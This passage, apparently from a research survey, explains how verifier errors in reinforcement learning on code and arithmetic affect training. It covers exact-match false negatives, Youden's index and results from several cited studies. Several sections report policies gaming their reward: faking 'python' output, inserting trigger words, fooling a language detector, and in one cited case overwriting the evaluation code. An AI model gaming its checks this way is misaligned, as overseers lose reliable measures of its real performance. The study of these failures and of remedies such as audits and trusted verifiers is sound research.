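Other criteria can't be checked by running code. In one task, the agent has to create a helper function for warning messages and use it throughout a project. Claude Opus 4.8 called the helper for the first line of a long message and printed the other lines directly. The output is the same as if the whole message had gone through the helper, so no test of the program's current output could detect the difference. The patch still fails a blocker because a later change to the helper would affect only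 the first line, which a maintainer could fairly object to.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that such criteria are subjective. To test them, each author tries to pass with a deliberately bad patch, writes a valid patch that differs from the reference, and writes four solutions of different quality to see whether the scores rank them correctly. Lu and colleagues report a false positive rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent models from training on them. In its catalog of benchmarks, the research group Epoch AI labels *FrontierCode 1.1* "Not enough info" and *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed".

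The method also takes a lot of work. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, so the 150 tasks in the first version took over 6,000 hours. At that rate, a training set the size of HardTests would take more than a million hours. A developer could use a language model's review as part of a training reward with less preparation, but would be relying on less carefully tested criteria.

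## How verifier errors change what the model learns

Suppose the policy writes eight programs for one problem and four are correct. A sound checker accepts those four. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so GRPO gives each correct program an advantage of +1 and each wrong program −1. If the problem has several valid outputs and the verifier uses exact match, the advantages depend on how many of the four correct programs produce the same output as the reference solution.

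| Correct programs accepted | Advantage if correct and accepted | Advantage if correct but rejected | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1.00 | (none rejected) | −1.00 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| 0 | (none accepted) | 0 | 0 |

If exact match accepts only one of the four correct programs, the update strongly reinforces that program and penalizes the other three as much as the wrong ones. If it accepts none, the model learns nothing from the group.

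The update in the third row still favors correct programs on average. The four correct programs have a mean advantage of +0.38 and the four wrong ones −0.38, a gap of 0.76 instead of 2. Whether many such updates have the same result as sound rewards depends mostly on whether the policy can learn a pattern in the errors.

### Random errors

An error is random if it depends only on whether the program is correct. The verifier then accepts every correct program with the same probability t, its true positive rate, and every wrong program with the same probability f, its false positive rate. Let J = t − f, and let s be the share of the policy's programs that are correct. The average reward is

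q = s × t + (1 − s) × f = f + s × J.

GRPO subtracts this average from each reward. The expected results are

- for a correct program, t − q = (1 − s) × J
- for a wrong program, f − q = −s × J

A perfect verifier has J = 1 and gives values of 1 − s and −s, so random errors multiply both values by J. The false positive rate cancels because it raises every program's expected reward equally. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation σ = √(q(1 − q)), which makes the expected gap between correct and wrong programs J/σ. In the third row of the table, J is 0.25 and σ is 0.33, so the gap is 0.76.

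Statisticians call J Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong programs equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong programs more often. On the flagged problems in the *ScaleBox* audit, exact match accepted 41% of reference solutions. If it accepted no wrong programs, J was about 0.41. For the four sets of generated checkers that Zheng and colleagues tested, J was between 0.75 and 0.85. These figures come from different problem sets, so they only suggest that a checker might roughly double the signal on problems that need one.

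As noted earlier, a policy that writes a correct program a tenth of the time can get more than half of its rewards for wrong programs, even with a fairly good checker. Training can still improve the policy, because the checker accepts any given correct program far more often than any given wrong one, and J measures this difference.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used J to predict the course of a whole training run. In the simplest version of their model, the policy has one correct behavior and one wrong behavior. If p is the probability of the wrong one and η is the learning rate, then

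dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)².

If J is positive, p falls toward zero, and noise only changes how long this takes. If J is negative, p rises toward one. If J is zero, the rewards don't push p either way. p also stays the same if the policy never succeeds (p = 1), because it produces no correct programs to reinforce.

To test this, the team trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems using GRPO with groups of eight. They treated the full test suites' verdicts as correct and flipped some at random. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems. The table gives averages over five runs, each making two passes through the training problems.

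| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Learning changed direction at J = 0, as the formula predicts. The policy still improved even when the verifier rejected 70% of correct programs. But none of the noisy runs caught up with the clean one in the time available, so only the theory supports the claim that they eventually would. The theory assumes no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Many training recipes include such a penalty, which makes the model's final performance depend on J, so noise lowers that performance as well as slowing learning.

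#### Why false positives cost more here

The two runs at J = 0.3 differ in predicted speed because they differ in σ. At the start, when the policy is right 12.8% of the time, the verifier that only makes false negatives rewards about 4% of programs, all of them correct, so σ is about 0.19 and J/σ is about 1.56. The verifier that only makes false positives rewards about 74% of programs, most of them wrong, so σ is about 0.44 and J/σ is only 0.68.

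These values apply to very large groups. In groups of eight, the verifier with false negatives would reject all eight programs about 73% of the time, and the model learns nothing from those groups. Including them reduces the two gaps to about 0.75 and 0.60. The calculation also treats all problems as equally hard, so it explains the order of the two results better than their size.

False negatives should become more harmful than false positives once the policy is right more than half the time, because rejections are then rarer and more informative than acceptances. Rad and colleagues connect the greater harm from false positives to a result about late training, but that result suggests that false negatives are worse at that stage. It predicts that the policy's error rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² without false negatives and only 1/t with them, where t is training time. False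 positives are therefore the more harmful random error mainly on problems the policy usually fails.

Other experiments show limits to the theory. In one described by Gupta and Joshi, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although J is 0.4 at that rate and the formula predicts only slower learning.

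### Errors the policy can learn

The derivation assumes that t is the same for every correct program and that f is the same for every wrong one. This assumption fails when the verifier's errors are systematic. If a verifier rejects correct programs that use one method and accepts those that use another, t depends on how often the policy uses each method, and the policy can raise t during training by avoiding the rejected one. Similarly, if wrong programs with some feature always pass, the policy can raise f by producing that feature more often. J then changes during training, and its initial value may predict the outcome poorly.

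In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The exact answer is always known, so they could add a chosen fault to a perfect verifier and track the policy's true success rate. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps each. The table shows how often the trained models were right on 500 new questions. Before training, the rates were 20.6% and 16.2%, respectively.

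| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that lack this marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
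| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

#### False negatives

The systematic false negatives did little lasting damage in three of the four runs. The policy first learned to avoid whatever the verifier rejected, then improved almost as if the verifier were accurate, an effect Egashira and colleagues call a delay.

In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Almost no correct answers earned a reward at first, but the policy learned a way around the rule from the few that did. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language.

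#### False positives

Accepting approximate answers caused learning to plateau well below the level of the clean run. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer the policy gave, so almost all groups had identical rewards.

When the keyword was "Certainly", the policy added it to otherwise normal solutions, so its arithmetic remained useful. When the keyword was "python", the policy imitated a program and its printed output but made up the number in that output. Rewarding "python" therefore reinforced a way of answering that produced wrong results, and the policy lost the skill it had started with.

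To predict such outcomes, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage. They take the outputs that contain the trigger before training and average the advantages that a perfect verifier would give them. A positive value means that outputs with the trigger are right more often than average. They then trained 51 models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four examples show the pattern:

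| Rewarded phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final true success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The phrase "reason step by" was common in the policy's outputs and appeared with poor answers. Rewarding it led the policy to repeat the prompt until it ran out of space. "Let me verify" also appeared with poor answers, but it was rarer, and the policy stopped using it while learning to solve the sums. A harmful loophole is therefore most dangerous when the policy already uses it often.

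#### Why the initial error rate can mislead

In another experiment, the verifier accepted wrong answers on only one side of the correct value, either too high or too low. This halved the range of wrong answers that could pass, so the verifier made fewer errors at the start. Despite the lower initial error rate, training went worse than with the full range, especially for OLMo, probably because the rewards now pushed the estimates in one direction.

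How reliably a trick fools the verifier also matters. When "python" earned a false reward only 80% of the time, training no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the policy stopped using the trick. This is somewhat reassuring for all-or-nothing code rewards, because a trick that fools the verifier on half of the inputs would almost never pass a suite of 20 tests, and so would rarely earn a reward.

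A checker that accepts NaN is more worrying, because printing NaN then passes every test of every numerical problem. By analogy with "python", this could cause a collapse if the policy already prints NaN fairly often. Too loose a tolerance may also be dangerous. For an instruction-tuned Qwen model that already came close to the right sums, training collapsed at every tolerance the team tried except a relative error of 0.0001, where it plateaued.

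Giving the model access to the verifier can be worse. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a model could overwrite the code that evaluated it. The model did so in 99.9% of its attempts, and its true success rate ended at 1.2%.

### Can the policy learn a tie-breaking rule?

Exact match produces systematic false negatives, which may merely delay training, as in the results on sums, if two conditions hold. The policy must sometimes produce an accepted answer by chance, and what it learns from one question must work on all the others. Both conditions held for the formula marker and for English, but a tie-breaking rule may satisfy both, one or neither.

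Suppose first that every reference solution in a dataset prints the smallest valid answer. A policy that sometimes does the same will earn more reward when it does, and it can apply the rule to new problems. The verifier's true positive rate on the policy's outputs then rises during training, so the verifier's errors delay learning.

Now suppose the reference solution puts the odd group first in half of the problems and last in the other half, and the problem statements don't indicate which. The policy can't learn from one problem which order the next one uses, so its true positive rate on new problems stays near 50%.

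If the policy's programs use a mixture of rules, the pushes toward each rule should roughly cancel across problems, while the push toward correct programs remains. The errors then act much like random errors with a J of about 0.5. If the policy always uses the same rule, its correct programs earn reward on half of the problems. On the other half, the checker rejects all of them, so the policy learns nothing from those problems.

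Training may itself move the policy from a mixture of rules to a single one. In a version of their model with several correct behaviors, Rad and colleagues show that GRPO tends to concentrate on whichever was most common at the start, even with a perfect verifier, which they call "winner-take-all" behavior. This reduces variety but doesn't lower rewards if the checker is sound, whereas under exact match every problem that uses another rule would gradually stop contributing to training.

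Finally, the policy can never match some stored outputs, such as the AtCoder answer that contains the date of the contest, so every attempt in every group gets a reward of zero. Egashira and colleagues similarly note that when a verifier rejects every answer in some domain, performance in that domain can at best plateau.

A policy that sees the training problems many times can also memorize the accepted rule for each one. Its reward would then rise with no gain on new problems, so a rising reward is weak evidence that the policy has overcome the false negatives.

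False negatives sometimes lower a model's final performance as well as delaying training, even when they come from simple formatting rules. When the verifier rejected answers without the formula marker, OLMo finished 8.9 points below the clean run. Gupta and Joshi also report a study of natural false negatives in mathematics, where the usual rules reject some correct answers. Training with those rules ended at 51.8%, compared with 54.5% after the researchers repaired the false negatives.

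Under exact match, the accepted form changes from one problem to the next, and none of these experiments tests that. It would most likely delay learning on problems with a common, reusable rule and lose usable training data on the rest. Exact match is unlikely to cause the kind of collapse seen with "python", because it almost never rewards a wrong program if the reference outputs are right and the tests are thorough.

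### What happened in training runs on code

#### Adding checkers to the same problems

Zheng and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, using GRPO and eight rollouts per problem. One run checked outputs by exact match alone, and the other also used generated checkers. They ran this comparison on 1,200 selected problems and again on all 26,000. Scores are the percentage of problems solved on a single try in two versions of LiveCodeBench.

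| Training problems | Reward | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 25.09 | 27.21 |
| 1,200 selected | Exact match | 27.24 | 27.94 |
| 1,200 selected | With checkers | 33.15 | 32.35 |
| 26,000 | Exact match | 37.19 | 34.12 |
| 26,000 | With checkers | 38.17 | 36.03 |

On the 1,200 problems, checkers raised the v5 score by 5.9 points, a large gain from changing only the reward. But the team had selected these problems because exact match rejected the reference solution and a checker accepted it, so they are close to the worst case for exact match. Ordinary datasets don't consist only of such problems.

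On the full dataset, checkers added 1.0 point on v5 and 1.9 points on v6. The model had flagged about 11% of these problems as needing a checker, so we would expect a small average gain. The gains amount to about three problems on each test, out of 279 on v5 and 170 on v6. The tests also overlap in time, since v5 runs from August 2024 to February 2025 and v6 from January to April 2025. Zheng and colleagues don't report repeated runs with different random seeds, so chance could explain much of these gains.

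LiveCodeBench leaves out problems with several correct outputs, so the gains are all on problems that exact match can grade. This suggests that better rewards on constructive problems also help with other kinds of problems.

The amount of data mattered more than the type of reward. The model trained on 26,000 problems with exact match outscored the one trained on 1,200 problems with checkers, and adding checkers to the larger dataset gave the best scores. A team choosing between cleaning a small dataset and using a much larger one that is mostly sound might do better with the larger one.

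#### Better tests and checkers together

Wang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the same problems twice, once with the old CodeContests tests and once with their rebuilt ones. With the rebuilt tests, success on LiveCodeBench rose from 95.8% to 96.5% on easy problems, from 78.6% to 81.2% on medium ones and from 32.9% to 34.0% on hard ones. They averaged 15 responses per problem.

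The rebuilt version has new inputs as well as new checkers, so the experiment doesn't show how much the checkers contributed. The experiment also used only problems on which the new tests had true positive and true negative rates of at least 90%, which favors the new tests.

The gains may seem small, given that the old tests rejected almost every correct program on about two in five of the problems in the original audit. One explanation is that Wang and colleagues trained with *DAPO*, which discards groups with identical rewards. If a problem's tests reject every program, the problem wastes computing time but doesn't push the policy in a wrong direction. The model mainly misses what it would have learned from those problems, and it may learn many of the same skills from the others.

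#### Weak tests on short exercises

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied natural false positives. MBPP is a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and MBPP+ adds about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 exercises, using the original tests for rewards in one set of runs and only the extra tests in the other. Each set had five runs of 400 steps, with matching random seeds. Zhang preregistered the main analysis, fixing it in writing before collecting the data.

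The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, but the models trained with the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher on 292 held-out exercises. The 90% confidence interval runs from −0.42 to +0.74, so the true difference could be zero. The inflated reward was therefore mostly a measurement error and had little or no effect on what the models could do.

This outcome is very different from the plateaus and collapses on sums, although both experiments involve systematic false positives. The likely reason is that the weak tests for each MBPP exercise let through different wrong programs, so learning to write one of them doesn't help with the next exercise. Programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones made up about 15% of rewarded programs throughout training. In 800-step runs with two other models, this share didn't grow either.

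The weak tests mostly failed to correct mistakes that the models already made. Zhang sampled programs from the untrained models on 11 exercises that produced many false positives. On nine of them, the typical wrong output was at least as common among the untrained model's passing programs as it was after training.

Some groups did push the policy the wrong way. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so false positives got all the positive advantage. But Zhang examined all 2,821 false positives from the main experiment and found that 48% had genuine bugs. The rest failed for other reasons, including faulty extra tests that reject correct code.

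The result is good evidence that weak tests don't necessarily ruin a training run, but it doesn't show that they are harmless. The models improved by only about two points on the held-out exercises, so even a complete failure to learn would have lowered the final score by only that much. The preregistered upper bound on the loss from weak tests is 0.75 points, more than a third of that improvement. The models were also small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the exercises were short. A stronger policy on longer tasks has more ways to find a trick that works on many problems.

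### Remedies and their measured effects

#### Auditing before training

Before training, Zhang ran an audit that required little compute, sampling 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and running them on both the original tests and the extra ones. An exercise's leakiness was the share of programs that failed the extra tests, among those that passed the original tests. Leakiness predicted well where false rewards would occur during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the 77 exercises that the audit flagged, false positives made up 45.9% of rewarded programs, compared with 2.1% on the others.

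The errors were also concentrated in a few exercises. Zhang estimates that repairing the tests for the worst 18 of the 250 exercises would remove about half of the false positives. The extra tests need checking too, since faults in them cause some of the apparent false positives. The held-out results give little reason to expect a better model from these repairs, but the training reward would become a more accurate measure of progress.

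A builder could run the same kind of audit for exact match by sampling programs from the starting model, running a checker on those that exact match rejects, and looking first at the problems with the most disagreements. These are the problems where the model's correct programs lose the most rewards because they break ties differently from the reference. The builder could leave for later any problem where the model's correct programs all happen to match the reference.

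An audit of this kind needs enough passing programs to examine, so it is most likely to miss false positives on hard problems. On three exercises that the audit had scored as clean, more than half of the rewarded programs later turned out to be false positives. The untrained model had passed those exercises only one to four times in 16 attempts, which left the audit very few programs to examine.

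#### Measuring errors during training

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the verifier's false positive and false negative rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. They also recommend reporting the reward from a trusted verifier next to the training reward. Comparing the two would have exposed the failures on sums, where the training reward kept rising while the true success rate stalled or fell.

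There is good evidence that early measurements of a verifier's errors go out of date. In one cited study, a language model that judged answers without a reference answer rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. In Zhang's experiment, the programs written during training revealed false positives on 74 exercises that the initial audit had missed.

If a trusted verifier is too slow to use at every step, using it at some steps can still help. Egashira and colleagues alternated between a faulty verifier and a perfect one. Using the perfect verifier every tenth step was enough to make most runs that would have plateaued learn late instead, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. The policy usually kept producing the trigger but combined it with correct reasoning, so all its outputs passed the faulty verifier and only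 the perfect one still provided a learning signal. For code, this might mean running a much larger test suite and a carefully reviewed checker on every tenth batch. The method still needs testing on code, because the experiment used only sums.

#### A second check on rejected answers

Rechecking only rejected answers can reduce false negatives. Gupta and Joshi describe TinyV, a method for mathematics in which a small language model rechecks answers that the usual rules reject. TinyV raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per training step. *ScaleBox* takes the same approach for code, running a checker only after exact match fails.

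Another method in the survey sends about 10% of rejections to a small model to estimate how often the rules reject correct answers, then adjusts the training update for that rate. In a test with artificial false negatives that depended on formatting, training with this adjustment scored 31.2, versus 20.4 without it. With real verifiers, such corrections added 1.2 to 2.8 points.

This adjustment is less suitable for tie-breaking. It assumes that all correct answers face the same chance of rejection, whereas exact match rejects every correct program that breaks ties differently from the reference solution. Knowing that a verifier rejects 59% of correct programs doesn't reveal which of the rejected programs were correct. A checker can identify those programs and reward them directly.

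As with the *ScaleBox* checkers, a second check may add false positives, and according to the survey, TinyV's own false positive rate is unreported. If the second check has a loophole, any rejected answer could pass through it. The wrong programs used to test the second check should therefore include some that the policy wrote late in training.
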